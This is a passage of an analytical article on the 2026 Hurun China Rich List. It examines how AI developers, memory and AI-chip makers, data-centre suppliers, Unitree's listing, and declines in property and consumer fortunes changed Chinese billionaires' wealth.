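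Hurun had already counted Liang in March, so the lack of a price for DeepSeek would have been a better reason to leave him out in October 2025 than his statement about not commercialising it. Hoogewerf still described DeepSeek as not fully commercial in October 2026, so the main change was that investors had put a high price on it.

Leaving him out in 2025 also made his 2026 gain look larger. Hurun would have recorded a gain of 247 billion yuan if it had listed him at 33 billion in 2025, or about 95 billion if it had started from New Fortune's figure.

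Liang's fortune may grow further. In early October 2026, DeepSeek was close to raising at least another 80 billion yuan, again with Tencent and CATL as the main backers, China Money Network reported. DeepSeek had also hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. A listing would give Liang's shares a public price for the first time, as Unitree's listing did for Wang Xingxing's shares.

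### Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot AI

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in early January 2026, while still making heavy losses. Because their shares are publicly traded, Hurun can use their market capitalisation even though they have no profit.

Three founders of AI developers were new to the 2026 list. Liu Debing of Zhipu had 39.5 billion yuan, his co-founder Tang Jie had 27.5 billion and Yan Junjie of MiniMax had 22.5 billion.

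Hurun had valued two of these founders for its global list as of 15 January, a few days after the listings. Yan was then worth US$3.6 billion and Liu US$1.2 billion, according to China Speakers Bureau. By September, Liu's fortune had grown almost fivefold, to about US$5.9 billion, while Yan's had fallen to about US$3.4 billion. Unless Hurun changed its estimate of their stakes, investors had become much more optimistic about Zhipu and slightly less optimistic about MiniMax. Both companies build large AI models, so general enthusiasm for AI can't explain the difference.

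新浪财经 reported that Yang Zhilin, the 33-year-old founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the assistant Kimi, is the list's richest self-made person aged 35 or under. Hoogewerf said Yang might one day take first place. Yang's fortune is at least 5 billion yuan, the minimum for the list, and Zhang Yiming's is more than 130 times that minimum.

### Tencent and Pony Ma

Pony Ma lost 119 billion yuan, about a quarter of his wealth, even though his company, Tencent, invested heavily in AI. Tencent develops its own AI models and was the largest outside investor in DeepSeek's first funding round. Ma fell from third place to fourth, with 346 billion yuan.

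Hurun's explanation, according to 证券时报, was that Tencent's games, advertising and financial technology remained stable while share valuations in Hong Kong had temporarily fallen. This is only partly convincing, because Hong Kong's main share index, the Hang Seng, was just 1% lower than a year earlier. Investors must have marked down Tencent much more than the overall market.

Other Chinese technology companies had the same problem. By July, Tencent, Alibaba, the delivery company Meituan and Xiaomi were all buying back their own shares after steep price falls, according to *Will share buy-backs help Chinese big tech companies rescue battered valuations?* (Cao, 2026). Ma's fortune must have shrunk after January, when Hurun's global list still put it at US$66 billion, slightly more than in September 2025.

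Tencent's investment in DeepSeek was far too small to make up for this. It cost about 10 billion yuan, while Hurun put Tencent's market capitalisation at 3.2 trillion. Even if the stake became ten times as valuable, it would add only about 3% to Tencent's value.

In March, Hoogewerf said that the overwhelming returns from AI were going to people who already controlled data, computing power and platforms, The Standard reported. This pattern fits Zhang Yiming well but not Ma, even though Ma's company runs the messaging service WeChat and a large cloud business.

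As in 2021, Zhang probably did better than Ma partly because ByteDance has no daily share price. 钛媒体 argues that if ByteDance had been listed, its shares would have plunged on news of its lower profit margin. Nobody can test this, but Ma's experience makes it believable. Hurun valued the two men's companies at almost the same amount in 2026.

### How many AI fortunes there are

Hurun gave its AI label to about 160 people in 2026, or 10.4% of the list. Hoogewerf called AI "the biggest single wealth engine on this list". Industrial products had more people and more wealth, so he can't have meant that AI was the largest group. Securities Times (证券时报) put the 2019 figure at zero, which is doubtful because Tang Xiao'ou of the AI company SenseTime was on that year's list.

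The total looks especially surprising next to Hurun's global list from March 2026. According to China Speakers Bureau, Hoogewerf described AI as a sluggish source of wealth in China, and only two of the country's new billionaires on that list owed their wealth directly to AI. They were Liu Debing and Yan Junjie.

This is partly because the global list valued fortunes in mid-January, five months before DeepSeek's first funding round closed and before most of the rise in Zhipu's shares. Tang Jie's fortune was about 70% of Liu's in September. If the ratio was the same in January, Tang had about US$840 million, short of the US$1 billion needed for the global list.

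The two people counted in March were new billionaires, while the 160 counted in October include people who were rich long before, such as Zhang Yiming, who had been a billionaire for years. Newcomers to each list are people who weren't in its previous edition, so Liu and Yan were new to the global list in March and new to the China list in October.

The China list includes fortunes below US$1 billion, and 353 of its 1,529 people were in that range. If the people with the AI label were typical of the list, about 123 of them were dollar billionaires.

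Even this smaller number is too high to fit Hurun's March count of only 114 AI billionaires worldwide. China alone is very unlikely to have passed that total in less than eight months, so Hurun was almost certainly using a broader definition of an AI fortune in October. In March, it counted billionaires "linked to artificial intelligence companies". In October, according to 证券时报, the label covered people who were involved in AI and had it as their main direction, which could include a much wider range of businesses.

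Only nine of the people with the label are known to own companies that build large AI models: Zhang Yiming, the four DeepSeek shareholders, and the founders of Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot AI. There may be other developers, but much of the total probably comes from companies that supply or use AI. Hoogewerf's account of the year's new AI fortunes, for example, includes Chen Weiliang, who entered the list with 37.5 billion yuan from the chip designer MetaX.

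## Chip, computing equipment and robot fortunes in the same year

AI developers spend much of their money on data centres, so the boom also enriched the owners of companies that make chips and equipment for those centres. TrendForce, a market research firm, forecast in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) that the world's largest cloud companies would invest 98% more in 2026 than in 2025. The table shows how much the owners of six suppliers gained between the two snapshot dates.

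| Product | Company | Owners on the list | Gain in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server rails | King Slide | Lin family | 104 billion |
| Memory chips | ChangXin Memory (CXMT) | Zhu Yiming | 97 billion |
| Optical modules | Zhongji Innolight | Wang Weixiu and Wang Xiaodong | 82 billion |
| AI processors | MetaX | Chen Weiliang | 37.5 billion (newcomer) |
| AI processors | Cambricon | Chen Tianshi | 25 billion |
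| Data-centre space | Range Intelligent | Zhou Chaonan | about 19 billion |

A Taiwanese family whose company makes metal parts had the largest gain. Chen Tianshi, the richest of the chip founders, had one of the smallest because most of his wealth came a year earlier.

### Memory chips

DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, holds the data a computer is working on, and AI servers need large amounts of it. The most powerful servers also use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips and placed close to the processor.

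Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron sell almost 90% of the world's DRAM. As demand from data centres grew, manufacturers shifted production to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and server memory, which left less for phones and personal computers. So prices rose for ordinary memory too, including older types that these three companies no longer make in large amounts. Supply can't catch up quickly, because new factories are unlikely to produce much before late 2027 or 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *DRAM and NAND contract prices to climb again in Q2*.

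Memory prices probably rose most steeply in the spring of 2026, although Hoogewerf dated the jump to the summer. In March, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 58–63% in the second quarter. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a rise of only 13–18% in the third quarter. At those rates, memory costing 100 yuan in the first quarter would cost about 180 to 190 yuan in the third. The summer rise may have been larger than forecast, since Li's *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (2026) reported that suppliers were signalling increases of around 30%.

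DRAM manufacturers' worldwide revenue rose by 59.5% in the second quarter, to US$155 billion, while the amount of memory they shipped grew only modestly, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). TrendForce expected DRAM and flash memory to take up 47% of the cloud companies' investment in 2026, an amount nearly equal to their total investment in 2025.

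#### CXMT's listing

CXMT, founded in Hefei in 2016, is China's largest DRAM maker and the fourth largest in the world. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 50.8 billion yuan, more than eight times that of a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *China memory chipmaker CXMT's shares soar in a blockbuster share listing* (2026). For the first half, the company expected revenue of 110–120 billion yuan and a net profit of 50–57 billion, according to Xinhua's *China's memory chipmaker CXMT surges 465.82 pct on debut* (2026). That profit would be almost half of its revenue. TrendForce's estimate of US$14.6 billion in second-quarter revenue would bring the half-year total to about 150 billion yuan, so CXMT may have exceeded its own forecast.

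CXMT sold its shares at 8.66 yuan each, valuing the company at 579 billion yuan. They began trading in Shanghai on 27 July and closed that day at 49 yuan. The rise moved CXMT from 27th to first by market capitalisation among companies listed on mainland exchanges, well ahead of CATL at 1.84 trillion yuan and Kweichow Moutai at 1.61 trillion yuan, according to 郑's *长鑫科技A股市值排名第一* (2026). 北京日报's *长鑫科技市值盘中突破4万亿* (2026) reported that the shares touched 60 yuan four days later and CXMT's market capitalisation passed 4 trillion yuan. It was back at 4.02 trillion yuan on 17 August, according to IT之家's *A 股股王长鑫科技市值重回 4 万亿* (2026).

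If CXMT earned as much in the second half of the year as it expected to earn in the first, its yearly profit would be 100–114 billion yuan. Based on that profit, its price-to-earnings ratio was only five or six at the price at which it sold its shares, and 35 to 40 at the peak. The higher ratio makes sense only if investors expect memory chips to stay expensive or CXMT to sell many more of them.

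Prices may not stay so high. TrendForce noted in July that phone and computer makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford. Some of the demand from data centres also comes from stockpiling. American cloud companies' DRAM stocks grew in the second quarter because a shortage of central processors slowed server assembly, but TrendForce found that the companies were still buying more to prepare for a shortage expected in 2027. If that shortage is mild, they can use up their stocks and order less.

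#### Zhu Yiming's small stake

CXMT's founder, Zhu Yiming, ranked 39th on the 2026 list with a fortune of 109 billion yuan, 808% more than a year earlier, according to *AI fuels Chinese tech executives’ climb in wealth rankings* (Liu, 2026). His other chip company, GigaDevice, which he co-founded in 2005, designs flash memory.

金融界's *突破1000亿元！长鑫科技创始人朱一明身价暴涨* (2026) added up his known holdings on the day CXMT listed:

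- 2.38% of CXMT, worth 78 billion yuan at the closing price.
- 5.13% of GigaDevice, worth 15.6 billion.
- About 2.3 billion from selling GigaDevice shares in May.

This comes to about 96 billion yuan. Hurun's estimate five weeks later is 13 billion higher, which fits a further rise in CXMT's share price that took its market capitalisation to about 3.8 trillion.

Zhu owns very little of his company compared with other founders on the list. Chen Tianshi, for example, directly owns 28.32% of Cambricon. A stake of that size in CXMT would have been worth more than 1 trillion yuan on the snapshot date and would have made Zhu the richest person in China by a wide margin. Most of the gain went to other shareholders. Alibaba's paper profit on the first day was larger than Zhu's whole fortune. It had invested 7.6 billion yuan and gained more than 160 billion, according to 每日经济新闻's *长鑫科技市值突破4万亿元* (2026).

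Zhu can't spend most of his wealth either, because he promised not to sell any of his CXMT shares for ten years after the listing. He also promised to sell at most 20% of his remaining shares in each of the following ten years. Hurun still values the shares at the market price.

The price rise also helped smaller companies. Li Hu and Tian Hua, a married couple, own Demingli, which builds memory chips into finished storage products. Their fortune nearly tripled. A business like theirs can profit simply by buying chips before a price rise and selling its products afterwards.

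### AI processors and US export controls

An AI processor does the calculations needed to train and run AI models. Cambricon has designed such chips since 2016, when Chen Tianshi and other researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it. Huawei used a Cambricon design in a phone chip in 2017, and Cambricon's market capitalisation passed 100 billion yuan on the day it listed in 2020. But the company kept losing money. By April 2022 its shares had fallen more than 80% from their peak, according to 虎嗅网's *41岁，他登顶江西首富* (2026).

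Cambricon's recovery began in 2024 with a new chip, the Siyuan 590, which could run almost all the leading Chinese AI models. In 2025, the company's revenue rose by about 450% to 6.5 billion yuan, and it made its first annual profit, of 2.1 billion yuan.

Chen's fortune followed the share price:

| Snapshot date | Chen's fortune | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2024 | about 32 billion yuan | – |
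| 1 September 2025 | 180 billion yuan | up 148 billion |
| 1 September 2026 | 205 billion yuan | up 25 billion |

More than 85% of his gain over the two years therefore came in the first year. He still rose from 18th place to tenth in 2026, with a fortune of 205 billion yuan.

Chen's fortune changed little over the year as a whole but varied widely during it. At the end of June, Cambricon became the first company on Shanghai's STAR Market to reach a market capitalisation of 1 trillion yuan. Chen's direct stake was then worth about 283 billion yuan, slightly more than Liang Wenfeng's whole fortune on the 2026 list. If the list had used valuations from two months earlier, Chen would have been one of the year's biggest winners. By late October, his stake was worth less than 160 billion yuan.

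Cambricon's share price is much higher relative to its profit than CXMT's. In June 2026, an article in the magazine New Fortune, republished by 证券时报 as *5439亿元蝉联首富，他刷新中国纪录！*, put Cambricon's market capitalisation at 800 billion yuan. At that valuation, investors were paying about 380 times the previous year's profit. The article compared Cambricon with the property developer Country Garden, which had revenue of 150 billion yuan, 23 times Cambricon's, but a market capitalisation of around 10 billion.

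Chen Weiliang's company, MetaX, designs graphics processors, the product that made the American company Nvidia the leading supplier of AI chips. MetaX and Cambricon both compete with Nvidia for customers.

#### How the controls affect each kind of chip

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI processors, HBM and the machines that make the most advanced chips. These controls have affected Cambricon and MetaX mainly by removing a much stronger competitor. New Fortune reported that ByteDance and Tencent had turned to Chinese AI chips since 2025 because Nvidia's best products were hard to buy. The Chinese government also wants the country to depend less on foreign technology, which gives customers a reason to keep buying domestic chips even if the United States relaxes its controls.

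The controls help to explain why Cambricon could be worth more than 100 times its revenue of 6.5 billion yuan. Investors were betting that it would win a large part of the Chinese orders that Nvidia could no longer fill. That bet would look much worse if Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its best chips freely in China. Cambricon's rise also depended on its chips being able to run ByteDance's and Tencent's models, since the two companies would have had little use for them otherwise.

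Memory is different because the shortage is worldwide. Samsung's DRAM revenue rose by 63% in the second quarter and Micron's by 66%, although neither company benefits from Chinese customers' preference for domestic chips. CXMT's rose by 99%, from US$7.3 billion to US$14.6 billion. At the industry's overall growth rate, it would have reached about US$11.7 billion, so about 60% of the increase came from the worldwide boom and the rest from a larger market share. Chinese demand for domestic memory, new production lines or a more profitable mix of products may each explain some of that larger share.

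The controls also hold CXMT back by leaving it with little access to the best foreign chipmaking machines, so it has to rely on Chinese equipment makers. According to AsiaOne, the research firm Counterpoint expects CXMT's share of world shipments to grow from about 9% in early 2026 to 11% in 2028, but estimates that it needs at least 15% to compete in the long term. Some members of the US Congress also want to stop American companies from buying its chips.

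On the other hand, the ban on selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China gives CXMT an opportunity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told AsiaOne that the company was China's best chance of making its own HBM. If it succeeds, it could sell HBM to the Chinese designers of AI processors who need it.

### Equipment for data centres

Processors and memory need equipment to connect, hold and power them, and some of the year's largest gains came from this less famous equipment.

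Wang Weixiu and his son Wang Xiaodong of Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical modules, gained 82 billion yuan, more than three times as much as Chen Tianshi. Optical modules turn electrical signals into light and back so that servers can exchange data quickly through glass fibres. Large AI models need these fast connections because they run on many processors at once. Yicai reported in June that Innolight's market capitalisation had passed Kweichow Moutai's.

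King Slide makes the rails that let servers slide in and out of their racks. Its founding family, the Lins, had the third-largest gain of anyone already on the list, behind Zhang Yiming and the owners of Hengli, according to 新浪财经. Every rack needs many rails, and orders grow with the number of servers, whichever company designs their chips.

The two families' fortunes also depend much less on US export controls than Chen's does. The controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy but don't stop Innolight from selling optical modules abroad, and King Slide is based in Taiwan. New Fortune argues that China has an advantage in much of the physical equipment for AI, including optical modules and printed circuit boards, though it may be behind the United States in AI models and the largest computing clusters.

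Range Intelligent runs data centres, providing the buildings, electricity and cooling for customers' servers. Its owner, Zhou Chaonan, had 62 billion yuan, 43% more than a year earlier. Hoogewerf attributed the increase to a shortage of data centres suitable for AI. Her gain was the smallest in the table in yuan, but her percentage gain was three times Chen Tianshi's.

### Robots and the Unitree listing

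Robot makers mostly buy chips rather than supply data centres. Nearly 80 people on the list have the robotics label, which covers very different machines. The richest is Frank Wang, with 110 billion yuan, whose company, DJI, makes drones. Others include Qian Dongqi of Ecovacs, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, and Zhou Jian of UBTech, which makes humanoid robots.

Wang Xingxing's company, Unitree, makes humanoid and four-legged robots. It listed on the STAR Market on 19 August, raising 6.1 billion yuan by selling 40.45 million new shares, or 10% of the company, at 150.80 yuan each. The first trade was at 1,100 yuan, more than seven times the issue price, according to Liu and Zhang (2026) in *Unitree’s shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China’s hard-tech path*.

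The next table shows how this changed Wang's fortune, assuming that his wealth consists entirely of a stake of about 29.5%, the size implied by Hurun's figures for the first day. The share price and company value on the snapshot date are calculated from Hurun's estimate of his fortune.

| Date | Share price | Value of Unitree | Wang's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before trading began | 150.80 yuan | 61 billion yuan | about 18 billion yuan |
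| First trade, 19 August | 1,100 yuan | 445 billion yuan | about 131 billion yuan |
| Close, 19 August | 845 yuan | 342 billion yuan | about 101 billion yuan |
| Snapshot date, 1 September | about 580 yuan | about 235 billion yuan | 69.5 billion yuan |

Wang was briefly richer than Frank Wang of DJI on 19 August. He then lost about 30 billion yuan by the end of the day and another 30 billion over the next two weeks. The business probably did not change enough in 13 days to explain movements this large.

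The way the shares went on sale explains much of the jump. About 9.8 million accounts applied to buy them at the issue price. The shares were allotted in blocks of 500, so even if every new share had gone to these accounts, there would have been only about 81,000 blocks, fewer than one for every hundred applicants. Everyone else had to buy from someone who already had shares. The exchange normally limits a STAR Market share's daily price move to 20%, but sets no limit for the first five trading days, so the price could rise at once to whatever the most eager buyers would pay.

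Those buyers set a price for all of Unitree by trading at most 10% of its shares, none of them Wang's. Similarly, only about 6.5% of CXMT's shares could change hands on its first day of trading. Investors traded 66% of those available shares, for 141 billion yuan.

Even at the lower price of 1 September, investors expected a great deal from Unitree. At a price-to-earnings ratio of 20, a company worth 235 billion yuan would have to earn nearly 12 billion a year, about twice what Unitree raised from the listing. Hoogewerf believes robots entered large-scale commercial use in 2026. Wang's fortune depends on how quickly customers find enough work for the robots.

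Several founders of younger robot companies also joined the list, including Deng Taihua of AgiBot, Guo Yandong of AI² Robotics, Zhou Yong of robotic-hand maker LinkerBot, and 34-year-old Gao Jiyang of Galaxea. Hoogewerf gave no figures for them in his comments on the list, but each must have at least 5 billion yuan to qualify. Unitree's share price may also affect what investors will pay for stakes in similar companies, and therefore Hurun's estimates of their founders' wealth.

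### What the STAR Market added

In 2024, Hoogewerf blamed the small number of newcomers partly on a lack of stock market listings. Two years later, CXMT and Unitree listed on the STAR Market within four weeks of each other, both shortly before Hurun's snapshot date. CXMT's listing was the largest in the market's history.

By the snapshot date, shares in both founders' newly listed companies were trading far above their issue prices. At the issue price, Zhu's stake in CXMT would have been worth about 14 billion yuan and his whole fortune about 32 billion, rather than 109 billion. Wang would have had about 18 billion rather than 69.5 billion. If both companies had listed a few weeks later, Hurun would have had no market price to use, and its estimates for the two men might have been more than 100 billion yuan lower in total.

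These gains were not all a bubble, because the issue prices were also a poor guide to value. CXMT sold its shares for only five or six times its expected yearly profit, so a steep rise was reasonable. Unitree's rise is harder to defend, since buyers at the first trade had lost almost half their money by the snapshot date. Yet CXMT's shares ended their first day up 466% and Unitree's 460%, even though CXMT was earning tens of billions of yuan from a worldwide shortage and Unitree was at an early stage of its industry. This suggests that the first-day prices depended a lot on how few shares were on sale and how many people wanted them.

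Some of the new wealth may also have come at the expense of other shareholders. Before CXMT's listing, investors worried that it would draw money away from other Chinese technology shares, and the securities regulator held meetings to calm the market, according to *CXMT surges 472% on debut to become most valuable mainland China-listed firm* (Liu, 2026). GigaDevice's shares fell by the daily limit at one point on 27 July, so Zhu was losing money on his older company while making a fortune from CXMT.

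## Property, consumer and traditional manufacturing fortunes in the same year

Property, consumer goods and traditional manufacturing had very different years, although Hoogewerf places all three in the slow half of his "two-speed economy". Mainland developers disappeared from the top 100 after a long decline. Consumer founders lost much more money, though the biggest losers had made very large gains in 2025. Hoogewerf's claim is hardest to support for traditional manufacturing, because most of the manufacturers Hurun describes became richer.

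### Property

In the statement that Fortune published, Hoogewerf said that for the first time "not a single mainland property developer remains in the Top 100". The only property fortunes left there belong to what he called "the Hong Kong landlord families".

Wu Yajun of Longfor was the only mainland developer in the top 100 in 2025, in 100th place with about 57 billion yuan. Over the next year, Liang Wenfeng, Wang Xingxing, Zhu Yiming, Zhou Chaonan and Wang Zhiyong were among at least five people who rose past that figure. 新浪财经 reported that Wang Zhiyong, of the display maker HKC, joined the list with 64.5 billion yuan. Wu could therefore have left the top 100 without losing any money, unless at least five of the people ahead of her fell behind her.

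Property's share of the whole list would be better evidence. In 2025 it was 6.4%, or about 92 people. 证券时报 gives the 2026 shares of four industries, but not property's. Health came third with 8.3%, so property's share must be lower. If the same 92 people had stayed and nobody had joined them, the growth of the list alone would have reduced their share to 6.0%. Only a share well below that would mean that many property owners had left.

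#### The housing market

Official statistics show more clearly that developers are still in trouble. In 2025 they invested 17.2% less than the year before, and the value of new homes sold fell by 12.6%, according to now財經's *報告丨中國高淨值家庭數量降 香港20.5萬戶*. Investment fell faster in the first three quarters of 2026, by 20.6%, EconoTimes reported. If it falls at the same rate in the last quarter, developers will have invested about a third less in 2026 than in 2024.

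When a developer builds less, its share price falls because it will have fewer flats to sell in later years. But building less also saves cash, which may keep an indebted developer in business.

The property industry as a whole shrank much less, with value added (output minus the goods and services used up) falling by only 0.4% in the third quarter. That measure includes rents, estate agents' fees, property management and an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, all of which continue when building slows down. A landlord who collects office rents is in a much better position than a developer who has to keep selling new flats.

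#### The Hong Kong families

Property tycoons took the top three places in Forbes' February 2026 ranking of Hong Kong's richest people, according to TVB News' *Forbes 2026 HK's 50 richest unveiled* (2026).

Li Ka-shing had US$45.1 billion, almost US$8 billion more than a year earlier, and the family of the late Lee Shau-kee had US$34.9 billion, up US$5 billion, according to The Standard's *Forbes announces HKs richest 50 with Li Ka shing securing no1* (2026). Much of the Lees' gain came from a rise of more than 40% in the share price of their company, Henderson Land. Henry Cheng of New World Development was third on the Forbes list with US$26.1 billion.

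Forbes measured these changes from early 2025, so some of the growth came before Hurun's September 2025 snapshot. The families also own much besides property. Li's company CK Hutchison has large port, retail and telecoms businesses, and the Chengs control the jewellery chain Chow Tai Fook. The families' continued place in the top 100 therefore only partly reflects how Hong Kong property is doing.

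#### Households below the cut-off

The slump probably did more damage to rich people with far less than 5 billion yuan. In a 2026 white paper, Hurun and the Bank of East Asia estimated that the number of households with at least 100 million yuan had fallen by 3.1% to 126,000, and the number with at least 10 million yuan had fallen by 2.9% to about 2 million. now財經 reports that property was the main drag on their wealth, but that volatile share prices and weaker profits at private companies also contributed.

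The number of very rich households fell while the Hurun China Rich List grew to a record length. Most people on the list have their wealth in a company's shares, while a household with 10 million yuan may have most of its money in one or two flats, whose value gains little from a recovery in technology shares.

### Consumer goods

Consumer fortunes fell "across the board", according to Fortune's report of Hoogewerf's comments, but the number of people on the list with such fortunes hardly changed. Consumer goods made up 10.3% of the list in 2025 and 9.7% in 2026, or about 148 people in both years. Either most owners became poorer without falling below the cut-off, or newcomers replaced those who left.

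The table shows three of the best-known losers.

| Founder | Company | September 2024 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong Shanshan | Nongfu Spring | 340 billion yuan | 530 billion yuan | 410 billion yuan |
| Lei Jun | Xiaomi | 130 billion yuan | 326 billion yuan | about 170 billion yuan |
| Wang Ning | Pop Mart | about 28 billion yuan | 182 billion yuan | about 90 billion yuan |

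Hurun says Wang's fortune has halved from its peak. His 2026 figure of 90 billion comes from halving Hurun's September 2025 estimate, on the assumption that this was the peak. If the peak was higher, he has more than 90 billion.

Hurun measures their losses against the unusually high values of September 2025, and all three men are still richer than they were two years ago.

#### Why Zhong Shanshan lost 120 billion yuan

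Hurun attributes Zhong's loss to a fall in the share price of Wantai Biological Pharmacy, a vaccine maker he also controls, and describes Nongfu Spring's bottled water business as steady. But Hurun also says that about 80% of his fortune comes from Nongfu Spring, so Wantai is unlikely to have caused most of the loss.

If Nongfu Spring made up 80% of his fortune in both years, his stake in it fell by 96 billion yuan, from 424 billion to 328 billion, while his other holdings, including Wantai, fell by only 24 billion.

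The size of his stakes lets us test this. According to 东方财富网's *财富一年缩水1200亿！钟睒睒从首富滑落至第二* (2026), Zhong holds about 84% of Nongfu Spring and 71% of Wantai, partly through his company Yangshengtang. On 27 October, Wantai's market capitalisation was 30 billion yuan, after its shares had fallen more than 40% since the start of the year. His Wantai stake was therefore worth about 21 billion yuan, having lost about 15 billion.

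To account for the whole loss of 120 billion, Wantai's market capitalisation would have had to fall by about 170 billion yuan, more than five times what the company is now worth.

The timing also counts against Hurun's explanation. The Standard reported that Hurun's global ranking valued Zhong at US$74.66 billion (about 520 billion yuan) in mid-January. Nearly all of his loss, about 110 billion yuan, therefore came after that date, and Wantai accounted for only about 15 billion yuan of it.

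The yuan's rise against the US dollar also contributed to the fall in Zhong's fortune. Nongfu Spring's shares trade in Hong Kong dollars, which are tied to the US dollar, while Hurun measures changes in yuan. Hurun converted fortunes at about 7.1 yuan to the US dollar in 2025 and 6.7 in 2026, so Zhong's shares would have lost about 6% of their value in yuan even if their price in Hong Kong had stayed the same.

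Put together, the loss looks roughly like this:

| Cause | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Lower price of Nongfu Spring's shares in Hong Kong | 71 billion yuan |
| Weaker Hong Kong dollar | 25 billion yuan |
| Lower price of Wantai's shares | 15 billion yuan |
| Other assets and rounding | 9 billion yuan |

How his losses split between Nongfu Spring and Wantai depends on how much of his fortune was in Nongfu Spring in 2025. If it was 75% rather than 80%, the stake still lost about 70 billion yuan, more than four times his loss on Wantai. On 27 October the stake was worth about HK$385 billion, or about 330 billion yuan, which also fits Hurun's figure of 80%.

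Nongfu Spring's shares seem to have fallen by nearly a fifth in Hong Kong dollars, though Hurun may well be right that the water business is steady. Most of the decline in Zhong's fortune came from Nongfu Spring's lower valuation, and Wantai added to it.

#### Pop Mart and Xiaomi

Most of Wang Ning's loss came much earlier than Zhong's. His fortune had already fallen to 110 billion yuan by January 2026, according to Deep News' *2026 Hurun Global Rich List Reveals Pop Mart Founder's Position* (2026). If he now has about 90 billion, roughly four-fifths of his loss came within four and a half months of the September 2025 snapshot.

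Whether Wang's fortune rose or fell also depends on the starting date. In March, Hurun reported the January figure as a gain of 132%, because Wang had only about 47 billion yuan in January 2025. Seven months later, Hurun described his fortune as half of its peak. Both statements are correct, because his fortune rose sharply in one summer and then lost part of that gain.

His fortune most likely fell because investors lost confidence that the Labubu craze would last. This could have happened even if Pop Mart's toy sales had not dropped.

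Hoogewerf called Lei Jun the "biggest faller" of 2026. Lei's fortune halved to US$25.1 billion. This loss of more than 150 billion yuan was larger than Zhong's.

The memory chip shortage that made Zhu Yiming rich may have hurt Xiaomi. When memory costs more, Xiaomi must raise prices or accept lower profit, and it sells many cheap phones to customers who would notice a price rise. Its share price had also risen so much in 2025 that investors had more reason than usual to sell when costs went up.

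#### Weak household spending

Chinese consumers were spending cautiously. Retail sales grew by only 1.3% in the first half of 2026, according to official figures cited in *China's dual-velocity economy*, an analysis by the Swiss investment group Pictet. Fortune reported that small business owners said their customers were cutting back.

The housing slump is one cause. For many Chinese families a flat is the largest thing they own, so when its price falls they feel poorer and save more. PwC's *China Economic Quarterly Q1 2026* (2026) attributes weak borrowing in 2025 partly to such precautionary saving. New bank lending fell to 16.27 trillion yuan that year, the lowest in seven years. AMRO, an economic research organisation serving governments in East and Southeast Asia, found in its 2025 review of China that property was weakening domestic demand.

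Weak spending can explain only part of the losses, because households were already cautious in 2025, when the same fortunes were soaring. It matters more through its effect on investors' expectations. Pop Mart and Xiaomi had to keep growing very fast to justify their September 2025 share prices, which is difficult in a market where total sales barely grow. The same slow market posed less risk to companies with lower valuations.

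#### Tea, coffee and gold

Hoogewerf named four founders as exceptions to the downturn: Zhang Junjie of the tea chain Chagee, Nie Yunchen of the tea chain Heytea, Lu Jianxia of the coffee chain Manner, and Xu Gaoming of the jeweller Laopu Gold. He described them as new dollar billionaires in small luxuries and services.

These exceptions are weaker than they appear, because Hoogewerf was talking about the past two years rather than the past year. Xu, for instance, was already on the 2025 list. A founder could have become a billionaire in the 2025 boom, lost money in 2026 and still count as one of Hoogewerf's examples.

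People can still build large consumer businesses from nothing. Only six people aged 35 or under on the 2026 list made their own fortunes. Three of them sell tea or coffee, including Zhang, who at 31 is the youngest self-made person on the list. The other three work in AI, robots and cameras.

Their products also suit cautious customers. People who have given up on a new flat or car can still afford a treat such as a cup of tea or coffee. Pictet found that foreign luxury shops had cut back their expansion plans while shoppers moved towards Chinese brands that offered better value. Laopu Gold is expensive, but it is a Chinese brand, and its jewellery keeps some of its value as metal, which may appeal to people trying to save.

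### Traditional manufacturing

Hoogewerf also said that wealth in traditional manufacturing had shrunk. This is hard to check because neither Fortune nor 证券时报 names a traditional manufacturer who lost money, and 证券时报 gives no separate figures for these manufacturers.

The category closest to traditional manufacturing is industrial products, whose share of the list rose from 16.5% to 18.5%, or from about 237 people to 283. 证券时报 attributes the increase mainly to consumer electronics parts, car parts and robots. Zhou Qunfei, whose company Lens Technology makes glass for phones, is now China's richest woman, with 127 billion yuan.

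More names do not prove that existing owners gained, because newcomers can hide losses among the people who were there before. But the owners of several large manufacturers did become much richer:

| Owners | Company | Products | Fortune in 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Weijie | Jereh | Oil and gas equipment | – | up 141% |
| Ren Yuanlin | Yangzijiang | Ships | – | up 68% |
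| Chen Jianhua and Fan Hongwei | Hengli | Textiles, chemicals, ships | 302 billion yuan | up 59% |
| Robin Zeng | CATL | Batteries | 385 billion yuan | up 17% |
| He Xiangjian and family | Midea | Household appliances | 310 billion yuan | up 12% |

#### Hengli's ships

Chen Jianhua and Fan Hongwei surprised Hoogewerf more than anyone else on the list. They started the year with 190 billion yuan and gained 112 billion, second only to Zhang Yiming among people already on the list. They entered the top ten for the first time, in sixth place. Yicai Global mistakenly reported that their fortune had almost tripled from 112 billion yuan, though the same article elsewhere gives that figure as the amount they gained.

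The couple made their first money in textiles and chemicals and moved into shipbuilding four years ago. Orders for very large oil tankers quickly made Hengli an important shipbuilder. The shipyard then went public through a backdoor listing, in which a private business merges into a company that is already listed. The listed company's market capitalisation at one point passed 200 billion yuan.

Part of their success must come from good conditions for shipbuilders in general, since Ren Yuanlin's fortune grew by an even larger percentage. Investors can also see much of a shipyard's future revenue in its order book, an advantage toy makers lack, because customers order a tanker years before delivery and usually pay in stages.

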